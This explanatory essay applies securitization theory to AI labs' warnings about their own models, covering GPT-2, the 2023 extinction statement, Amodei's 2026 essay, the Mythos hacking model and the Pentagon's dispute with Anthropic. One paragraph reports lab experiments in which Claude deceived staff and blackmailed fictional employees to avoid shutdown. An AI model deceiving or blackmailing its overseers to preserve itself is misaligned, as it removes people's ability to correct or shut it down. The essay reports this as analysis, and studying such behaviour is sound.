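# How AI labs frame their own models as security threats, and what follows

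## What securitization theory says

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the idea in the 1990s as part of international relations research. Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. Researchers have since used it to study migration, transnational crime, HIV/AIDS, terrorism, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

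AI is an odd case for the theory because some of the warnings come from the companies that build the technology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said publicly that their own models could help cause catastrophes, and some of their statements compare the models to weapons. For thirty years, securitization scholars have asked whether similar talk about other subjects leads governments to take emergency powers, and who benefits if they do.

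### Utterances that do things

The theory rests on the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. For example, a person gets married by saying "I do" at the right point in a wedding. According to E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory*, Austin separated the act of saying something (locutionary) from what a speaker does *in* saying it (illocutionary) and *by* saying it (perlocutionary) in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). If a guide tells walkers that the ice on a lake is thin, she performs the illocutionary act of warning them, even if they walk on. If they get frightened and turn back, frightening them is the perlocutionary act.

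Illocutionary acts work by convention, so they can misfire. They require an accepted procedure, which the right people must carry out completely in the right circumstances. Austin imagined a man who smashes the bottle on a new ship's bow and names it the *Mr. Stalin*. Nobody has appointed him to name the ship, so it does not get the name.

In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver looked at what officials do when they use the word "security". Scholars were then arguing over how far to stretch the concept beyond armies and borders. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for instance, tied it to four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver thought this emptied the word of meaning, since almost any misfortune would then be a security problem. He argued that when a state's representative calls something a security problem, they claim a special right to use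 any means necessary to stop it. Saying the word makes the claim, just as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

Securitization theory models security claims on war. A state that loses a war may lose its sovereignty, so the war takes priority over every other question while it lasts. Leaders can apply the same reasoning to nonmilitary matters. When they call a protest movement a security problem, they are arguing that the country must deal with it first, because failure would make all other questions irrelevant. Wæver was wary of this because the word "security" makes people think of threat and defence and expect the state to do the defending, which may be a poor way to handle a problem like pollution. Those in power can also use the word to take control of an issue. He therefore did not regard security as a good to maximise, and his slogan was "less security, more politics!"

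### The scheme of 1998

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises, develops this idea by placing every issue on a scale. Issues at one end lie outside politics altogether. Political issues, in the middle, receive government money and are debated by legislators under the usual rules. Securitized issues, at the far end, are handled by leaders outside those rules as matters of survival. An issue can move along the scale in either direction.

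The scheme has five elements. The *securitizing actor* is whoever presents the issue as a threat to survival, usually someone with political, military or economic standing. The *referent object* is what the actor says needs protection, which might be a state, an industry, a religious community or an ecosystem. The *existential threat* is the alleged danger to the referent object's survival. *Extraordinary measures* are actions that bypass the usual rules of debate, disclosure, law or oversight. The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, such as officials, legislators or voters. A statement that presents something as an existential threat and asks for exceptional measures is a *securitizing move*, and it becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, the argument need only win enough support that a government could adopt an emergency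 measure, even if it never does.

Wæver's main example, Communist rule in Eastern Europe during the Cold War, has all five elements. The actors were the ruling parties. The referent object was the socialist order, which in practice included the parties' own hold on power. The threat took many forms, because governments with little support at home saw danger in almost any contact between their citizens and the West. Western governments, more confident of their legitimacy, mostly used the word "security" only for military matters. The extraordinary measures ranged from police repression to invasion by allied armies, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

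The party's inner circle had to believe in a call to order enough to act on it, but ordinary citizens did not have to agree. In earlier crises, the party dropped its leader, a new one called for order to be restored, and the elite accepted the call. In 1989, after years of economic failure, nobody wanted to make the call, and the regimes collapsed from the centre. Wæver describes this as a failed speech act. Early that year he had written that the possibility of failure was the most interesting thing about speech acts, and he admits that he did not draw the obvious conclusion.

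Members of the school call the things that help a move succeed "facilitating conditions". McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, lists them as the form of the statement, the position of the speaker and the historical resonance of the threat. A statement in the right form says that something vital is in danger, that a point of no return is near, and that there is a way out if people act now. Position matters because an audience will believe a defence minister about missiles more readily than a stranger. Resonance matters because tanks massing on a border need less explanation as a threat than a chemical in a river. These conditions make acceptance more likely but don't guarantee it. In 1989 the East European communist parties still held office and could still make statements in this form, but their own senior members no longer believed them.

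Securitization scholars deliberately set aside the question of whether a threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) defines securitizing an issue as portraying it persuasively as a danger to survival, whether or not it is one. Governments also securitize real threats, such as an army that crosses a border. Critical Legal Thinking compares terrorism with traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year. Societies accept the accidents as a fact of life, while governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify surveillance, wars and the suspension of civil rights. The comparison is good evidence that something other than the death toll drove the response, but weak evidence that the fear was foolish, because terrorists can plan larger attacks. Judging whether a particular emergency was justified requires evidence about the danger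 itself and separate criteria, which other scholars have proposed.

### Do the words do the work?

Scholars disagree about what gives a securitizing move its force. Wæver's 1995 chapter treats the utterance itself as the act of securitization, whereas the 1998 book treats it as only a move until an audience consents. McDonald noticed this shift and suspected a tension within the theory. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori 2025) describes two camps that have formed since. The "philosophical" camp, which includes Vuori and Wæver, focuses on the words and what a speaker does in uttering them, while the "sociological" camp focuses on the audience and the circumstances.

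Thierry Balzacq's *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) is the best-known statement of the sociological reading. The three faces are political agency, audience and context. Balzacq sees a securitizing actor as a strategist trying to persuade an audience. Success depends on current circumstances, on what the audience already fears and believes, and on the power of both speaker and audience, so the same sentence may succeed in one year and fail in another.

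McDonald argues that the theory is too narrow, and he tests it on the treatment of asylum-seekers in liberal democracies after 2001. The theory fits part of this case, since leaders described asylum-seekers as a threat to national sovereignty and identity, and governments deployed troops and tightened border controls. But images and routine practices can have the same effect as speeches. Television pictures of the World Trade Center had that effect in September 2001. Didier Bigo and the Paris School locate securitization in everyday surveillance and border checks by officials, often with no dramatic speech to prompt them. McDonald also objects that the Copenhagen scholars look only at the moment of the speech, though fears may have built up over years, and that they define security only through threats. He cites Roxanne Lynn Doty, who had pointed to ways of thinking about security and immigration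 that put immigrants' needs first.

Vuori argues against this by returning to Austin's distinction between perlocutionary and illocutionary effects. A securitizing move may sway or frighten an audience, which is a perlocutionary effect. It may also change people's rights and duties with regard to an issue, as a judge does in passing sentence, which is an illocutionary effect. Vuori grants that context matters to both, but he and Wæver resist treating it as the cause, because if circumstances produce securitization then no speaker is responsible for it. Vuori adds that even a failed move changes the context, since later speakers have to take it into account. Other scholars in the philosophical camp go further and argue that talking about security can be a way to gain authority as well as to use it. That possibility matters most for speakers who hold no public office, such as company executives.

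Much of this disagreement is about evidence. Vuori points out that a scholar can identify a statement's illocutionary force (the act it performs, such as requesting or warning) from the statement alone, but not its effects on an audience. A text is therefore enough to show that someone asked for exceptional treatment of an issue. Showing that the request changed anything requires evidence of who accepted it and why, from votes, testimony, internal documents or the timing of decisions. Balzacq and two co-authors warned in 2016 that researchers would struggle to choose between rival explanations as long as they left the audience unspecified. *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, an article from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, starts from that warning. A minister may need parliament's votes, an agency's cooperation and the public's patience, and may well get only some of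 these.

Ido Oren and Ty Solomon argue in *WMD, WMD, WMD* (2015) that the audience for a security claim can also be one of its speakers. They study the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003, which it built around the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". The phrase is ambiguous, since it covers both mustard gas and hydrogen bombs. Oren and Solomon attribute its power to repetition, which they liken to chanting a ritual formula. Officials kept saying it, journalists and citizens took it up, and by joining in, the audience helped make the danger a settled fact of public life. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the administration also argued from particulars, such as aluminium tubes and mobile laboratories. Still, it seems a mistake to look only for arguments that an audience weighed and accepted, because a widely used phrase that few people define may also establish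 a threat.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

People often talk about dangers without calling for emergency powers. Olaf Corry, writing about climate change in 2012, called this milder treatment "riskification"; a plainer term is risk-based framing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a comparison by Rhinard and colleagues (2024) that distinguishes it from both threat-based framing and ordinary politics.

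| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers present the issue | Direct harm that endangers the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm later | Something people can measure, adapt and govern |
| What they ask for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
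| What acceptance justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy or unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Compromise |

Flooding shows the difference. An engineer who wants higher dikes because rivers may rise over the coming decades is talking about risk, and the money for the dikes goes through the usual budget. A governor who says the city will drown tonight and wants to seize private boats without a court order is talking about a threat. A council debating whether to spend money on dikes or schools is engaged in ordinary politics. Threat framing also tends to involve an enemy, while a risk usually has diffuse causes instead.

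Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used the distinction to sort twenty-five American texts about AI from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty codes and counted which codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times. This is consistent with the two framings being separate ways of talking about AI, but "militarization" also appeared with "risk" 27 times, and the counts depend on how the researchers chose and coded a small set of texts. They found President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly risk-based, though it also names national security as something to protect. Two texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, contained neither framing and read as ordinary politics.

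Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count risk-based framing as a form of securitization. It seems clearer to reserve the term for threat-based framing, because speakers ask to step outside the normal rules only when they frame something as a threat. A speaker may use both in one document, describing a risk in one paragraph and demanding emergency treatment in the next.

### Protecting humanity, and ending the emergency

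Most of these cases are *national securitizations*, in which the referent object is a nation and the danger often comes from a rival state. Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to larger scales in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). In a *macrosecuritization*, the thing to protect is larger than any nation, such as all humanity, and one great danger organizes many smaller securitizations beneath it. The Copenhagen School had earlier argued that little securitization would happen at this level. States easily cast one another as threats, but it is hard to find an audience for a danger to the whole world because there is no world parliament to accept the claim. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver asked whether they had underestimated how much securitization happens there.

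The two kinds can coexist, but they often conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that competition between states can undermine the coordination a global danger requires. A government that hears "this technology could destroy humanity" may conclude that it should cooperate with its rivals, or that it must get the technology before they do. Nathan Sears has studied how governments responded to earlier dangers of this size.

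*Desecuritization* means returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political debate. Wæver took the idea from Cold War détente, when West German leaders reasoned that if they stopped threatening the Eastern regimes, those regimes would lose their excuse for treating every contact as subversion. The Copenhagen School generally prefers desecuritization to securitization. Some critics reply that a danger such as climate change is grave enough that governments ought to securitize it to raise the resources needed to address it.

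Leaving the emergency is harder than declaring it. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, explains that nobody can desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps everyone talking about threats. She finds four forms of the process in the literature:

- The parties may stop using the language of security while the larger conflict remains in the background, as in détente.
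- One threat may take the place of another.
- People may resolve the original danger and bring the issue back into open politics.
- An issue may simply drop out of sight, which can leave people who are still in danger without a voice.

Hansen also points out that when the public accepts a securitizing move, it often accepts secrecy too. It may then lack the information that would change its mind, so she describes consent as a leap of faith. The move becomes even harder to challenge once officials have made the emergency routine, because they no longer need to defend it in speeches that critics could answer.

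### Five questions to ask of a statement

Introductions to the theory often reduce it to a few questions. E-International Relations suggests asking whom security is for, from what, and by whom. For statements about AI, it helps to ask five questions.

1. **Who speaks?** Look at the speaker's office and expertise, and at what the speaker stands to gain. An interest in the outcome does not make the statement false.
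2. **What does the speaker want to protect?** A nation and humanity are different referent objects, and speakers sometimes slide from one to the other within a paragraph.
3. **Who or what poses the threat?** In the case of AI the answer might be a foreign government, a criminal who uses the model, or the model itself, and each points to a different remedy.
4. **What measure does the speaker ask for?** A request for testing standards or a new statute belongs to risk-based framing or ordinary politics. A request for secrecy, or for powers free of the usual oversight, is part of a securitizing move.
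5. **Which audience accepted it?** The statement itself cannot supply the answer. It has to come from what officials, legislators or the public did afterwards, and from evidence that they did it because of what they had heard.

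## What the labs have said about their own models

OpenAI published one of the first of these warnings, *Better language models and their implications*, in February 2019. The company had trained GPT-2, a program that predicts the next word of a text, on eight million web pages, and the program could continue many openings in fluent English. The researchers announced that they would hold back the full model and publish a much smaller one, because they feared that people would use the full version to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or produce spam. They called the decision an experiment and were not sure it was right. They knew that other teams could reproduce the model, but hoped to keep that group small while the field discussed what to publish. They also suggested that governments consider monitoring AI's spread and social effects more systematically.

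OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8 percent the size of the full model and the May version about a quarter. Selected outside researchers studied the larger versions. By August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions and knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI published the full model that November. The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that the caution was needless, since the most capable version was not yet public and people who fake text rarely announce it. Three of the post's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

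The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety in May 2023, called for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of leading labs, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories and noted that those from industry were building the technology themselves.

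Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the sentence as threat-based macrosecuritization, because it presents extinction as the danger, treats the matter as urgent and puts AI beside nuclear war. That seems half right, since the signatories described an existential threat to humanity but named no measure against it. Governments handle pandemics partly through ordinary health budgets and partly through emergency powers, so the sentence's comparison with pandemics fits either kind of response. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* is a little more definite. It includes a call for the same level of effort that countries have put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, and it describes that effort as successful cooperation. It refers to "future AI systems", so the lab heads were not calling any product they sold in 2023 an existential threat.

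### Chips, models and four dangers

Amodei made the best-known weapons comparison on 20 January 2026, in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. President Trump was easing a ban on advanced AI chip exports, which would let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei calls such sales a big mistake and says "it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

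Amodei's remark is about chips. He was not describing Claude, Anthropic's family of models, as a nuclear weapon. But he believes that chips are the main thing China lacks for building very powerful AI, so anyone who accepts the comparison has some reason to think of the resulting models as weapons too. He did not take that further step in the interview.

Six days later, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He thinks AI systems could amount to such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years. A competent security official, he writes, would probably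 call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". His discussion of the dangers covers four claims that people often conflate when they call a model dangerous.

**The model is dangerous in criminals' hands.** Amodei worries most about biology. He argues that until now, the people able to make a plague have rarely wanted to, since they tend to be highly trained and have a lot to lose. An AI that coaches novices would give that ability to people who do have the motive. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, so it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that violent loners may lack the patience for a project lasting months.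 He replies that ideologically motivated terrorists have shown such patience, and that one success would be enough.

**The model is dangerous in a rival state's hands.** He mainly means the Chinese Communist Party, which he fears could use powerful AI to run drone armies, watch and persuade whole populations, and perhaps dominate other countries. He proposes denying it chips and chip-making tools, and supplying AI to the military and intelligence services of democracies. If he is right, it matters a great deal which country leads, and democracies have a reason to build capable models quickly, to defend themselves, that the threat from criminals alone would not give them.

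A model might pursue harmful goals that nobody gave it. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude deceived the company's staff after training on data that portrayed Anthropic as evil, and it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Critics say such tests entrap the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards. He also rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power over people, calling it a vague argument that its proponents mistake for proof. He wants better ways to train and inspect models, and laws that make companies disclose what they find.

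**The model is dangerous in the hands of one's own government.** Repression has always needed many people to carry out orders, and some refuse. With AI, a few officials could do without them. Amodei regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as illegitimate for any government, and he would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He is less strict about autonomous weapons because they can help defend a democracy, but he wants oversight to prevent there being too few "fingers on the button". He adds, with some embarrassment, that AI companies also pose this kind of danger.

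A measure that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. Restricting a model to vetted users keeps it from most criminals, but a model with harmful goals of its own could still act on them inside a vetted company. Giving the model to an army may deter a rival state but also make abuse at home easier. Amodei acknowledges these tensions. Shorter statements usually leave them out, so a listener told only that a model is dangerous has to guess which remedy the speaker has in mind.

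### Claude Mythos and restricted access

Amodei spent little of the essay on hacking. He thought cyberattacks were much less likely than biological ones to kill people, and that defenders had some hope of keeping up. Ten weeks later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not sell its newest model to the public because of the risk of hacking.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting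 to it.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and some of them might be less careful. It therefore gave the model first to organizations that could use it to repair their own systems:

- Eleven launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use it for defensive security work.
- More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software could scan their own code and open-source code with it.
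- Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens.
- It promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

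The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to release models of that class once it had better safeguards. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called this a "watershed moment for security". They expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that might be tumultuous.

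The announcement covers two of the four dangers. Anthropic feared that criminals would get such capabilities, and it named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. It did not present Mythos as a threat in its own right, and it treated the US government as a partner it was ready to help. The announcement also shifts from protecting the world's shared software to protecting the national security of democracies. Anthropic treated the new hacking skills as another reason to keep America and its allies well ahead in AI. But a flaw in Linux endangers people in every country, including China, so the need to repair it does not by itself show that one side must lead. That conclusion also requires the claim that rivals would use the same skills to attack.

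By October Anthropic had turned the arrangement into a standing system that sets each user's level of access by how far the company trusts them. Its expanded Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Security professionals apply for the one that suits their work, and Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access.

OpenAI had begun something similar before Mythos appeared. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026) dates OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program to February 2026. On the day of the Glasswing announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source saying that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model for a small set of companies in that program. In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview. OpenAI describes the program as a framework based on identity and trust,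 in which it vets defenders and its models then refuse fewer of their requests.

OpenAI's public language was milder than Anthropic's. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* quotes the company as saying that the preview was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The main difference was that it would answer more security questions. So Anthropic restricted a model because of what it could do, while OpenAI mostly restricted who could use abilities its general model already had, though both companies decide who counts as a defender.

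OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly described biological risk in terms of thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework list levels of biological and cyber capability at which the company should add safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI applied the stricter biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's strongest statement about extinction remains the one Hassabis signed in 2023. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports his view at Davos that China's technology was only months behind America's.

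### What the speakers asked for

The table puts the main statements through the five questions. Its last column covers only early responses, since official action on Mythos came later.

| Statement | Who speaks? | What do they want to protect? | Who or what poses the threat? | What do they ask for? | Who accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 post, 2019 | OpenAI, the developer | The public, from deception and abuse | Malicious users | Time for debate; government monitoring of AI's effects | Some other developers, who also released models in stages |
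| Extinction sentence, 2023 | Lab heads, academics and public figures | Humanity | Future AI, by an unstated route | A global priority, with no measure named | More than 350 signatories, whose signatures bind nobody |
| Davos remark, January 2026 | Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese labs | US national security | China, if it gets the chips | A block on chip sales | Not President Trump, who was easing the ban |
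| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Amodei | Humanity, democracy and civil liberties | Terrorists, China, AI itself, democratic governments and AI companies | Disclosure laws, chip controls, AI for democracies' defence, limits on state use | California and New York already had disclosure laws; Amodei complains that US policymakers had largely rejected his proposals |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic, which sells the model | Critical software; the US and its allies | Criminals and hostile states with similar models | Joint defensive work; a US lead in AI | The launch partners and more than 40 other organizations |
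| Trusted Access for Cyber, 2026 | OpenAI, which sells the models | Companies and their systems | Attackers who pose as ordinary users | Vetting before fuller access | Defenders who enrolled |

The GPT-2 post and Trusted Access for Cyber are examples of risk-based framing. In each, the company describes a possible misuse and takes a precaution with its own product. The 2023 signatories framed the risk as a matter of survival but did not specify a response. None of these speakers asked a government to suspend a law, avoid a legislature or act in secret.

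Amodei's essay is harder to classify. He writes of existential danger and ends by warning that there is no time to lose, as a securitizing actor would be expected to. But he also warns against the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because he thinks it produces a backlash. He wants laws to start with disclosure, exempt smaller companies and grow stricter only as evidence of danger accumulates. He does think there is a decent chance that "much more significant action" will eventually be justified, and an official who believes such action is already justified could cite him in support of emergency powers.

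He attaches the fewest conditions to his position on China. He calls it an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead in AI, and he wants the chip controls immediately. Export controls are an ordinary legal tool, which Congress authorizes and agencies administer, so he is not asking for extraordinary measures. But he still justifies them by pointing to a threat, with a named enemy and little time to act. His argument is also national, although the essay opens with a test that all humanity faces.

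Glasswing raises a different difficulty because Anthropic acted before asking anyone for anything. It kept a general-purpose product from the public on security grounds and chose who could have it. The decision resembles those that governments make about sensitive technology, and Anthropic made it without a public hearing or a right of appeal for those it left out. It bypassed no public rule, since a company may decline to sell its product. Anthropic asked governments to help keep America ahead and to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, but largely left them to decide how.

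### Counting words in official texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study of 25 American texts helps measure how much of this language is about threats and how much about risk. They counted which codes appeared together and calculated the share of each document's tags that belonged to each code. The clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order.

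| Code | NSCAI report, 2019 | Biden's executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% of tags | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's job shapes how it talks about AI, with a security commission focusing on rivals and the White House on problems to manage. They considered whether the party in power might explain the difference instead, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term. They had too few texts to tell, and one of Trump's own orders did not fit the pattern.

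Their figures support the first explanation only loosely. The highest "militarization" share in the comparison, 43.7 percent, comes from a Congressional Research Service report titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which has to discuss armies whatever its author thinks of the danger. Counts like these can show which topics a document emphasizes and which ideas appear together in it, but not whether the writer wanted emergency powers or whether any reader was persuaded.

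Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 terms along each text and linked terms that shared a window more often than chance would predict. They scored each link from 0 (no association) to 1 (the two terms always appear together). They used the resulting networks to examine which terms have the most links and which cluster around a word such as "safety".

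| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | "risk" | "high risk" | *anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" | "robustness" (0.383) | "health" (0.517) | "stability" (0.242) |
| Most influential terms in the network | "education", "employment", "finance" | "conformity assessment", "notified body" | "generative synthesis", "labelling" |

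Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. The EU certifies a product, American agencies manage a system's performance in each sector, and the Chinese state controls content to maintain social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it would obstruct coordination even among governments that wanted to cooperate.

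The European result looks solid, because "safety" and "health" share 715 windows, but the American one is fragile. A word that occurs once in a text falls into 15 overlapping windows. "Robustness" and "reliability", the second-closest neighbour, each fall into 15, so each apparently occurs only once in the whole American collection. A single sentence listing safety, reliability and robustness could have produced the finding that Americans treat safety as an engineering property. The published scores also imply that the American collection has only about 2,000 terms after cleaning. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts record how officials mean to govern, which may differ from how they enforce the rules.

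Neither analysis measures how the labs talk. Guo and Zhang used only official texts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's collection includes government and press texts, the extinction sentence, and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, but none of the companies' own announcements. Both collections predate Mythos.

Lab documents would therefore need separate coding, and counting alarming words would mislead. In Amodei's essay, the nuclear comparison appears in a passage on chip exports, while "legislation" appears mostly in passages on disclosure. A coder would have to record who poses the danger in each passage and what the company wants done about it. Where a company describes its own model as the danger, the coder should also note whether the company is asking others to restrict the model or announcing that it will restrict the model itself.

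## What the US government did about these models in 2026

Between February and June 2026, the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a danger to the military's supply chain over a contract dispute, then invited AI developers to show officials their most capable models before release. For eighteen days in June, it also required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models.

### Two limits in a contract

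*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest record of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department's counterintelligence agency knew of no reason to object, and it cleared the company for top secret work after an 18-month review, while those limits were in force.

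In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that legislators had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI would make possible. In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat implies the company is a danger to national security, while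 the second implies it is essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency on Truth Social to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that depended on it six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, noted that neither Trump nor Hegseth cited legal authority. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off Claude within days.

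Hours after the break, OpenAI announced it would provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Critics thought OpenAI's agreement gave the military wide latitude, including to surveil Americans.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

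Michael feared the developer's control over a tool the armed forces relied on, not what criminals or China could do with Claude. This fear comes closest to Amodei's aside that AI companies are a danger too.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
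|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, or otherwise subvert it | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. It can also suspend or debar the supplier, under rules that give the company notice and a chance to reply. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, remarked that the department had instead used a rarely used act. Section 3252 frees the secretary from the debarment procedure, but before designating a supplier he must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that milder measures are not reasonably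 available, and tell congressional committees which ones he considered. The department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin found that Hegseth had skipped most of this. Hegseth asserted that no milder measure would work, but there is no discussion of alternatives in the record or in his letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence office. Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic had no basis in the statute, which covers only purchases for sensitive national security systems.

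Lin had already blocked the measures on 26 March. In that decision, which circulates online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she noted that the government had never before applied the label to a domestic company. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could reach into the military's systems and switch Claude off. Officials had also spent the spring discussing how to use Mythos, and news outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were already deploying it. Lin concluded that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

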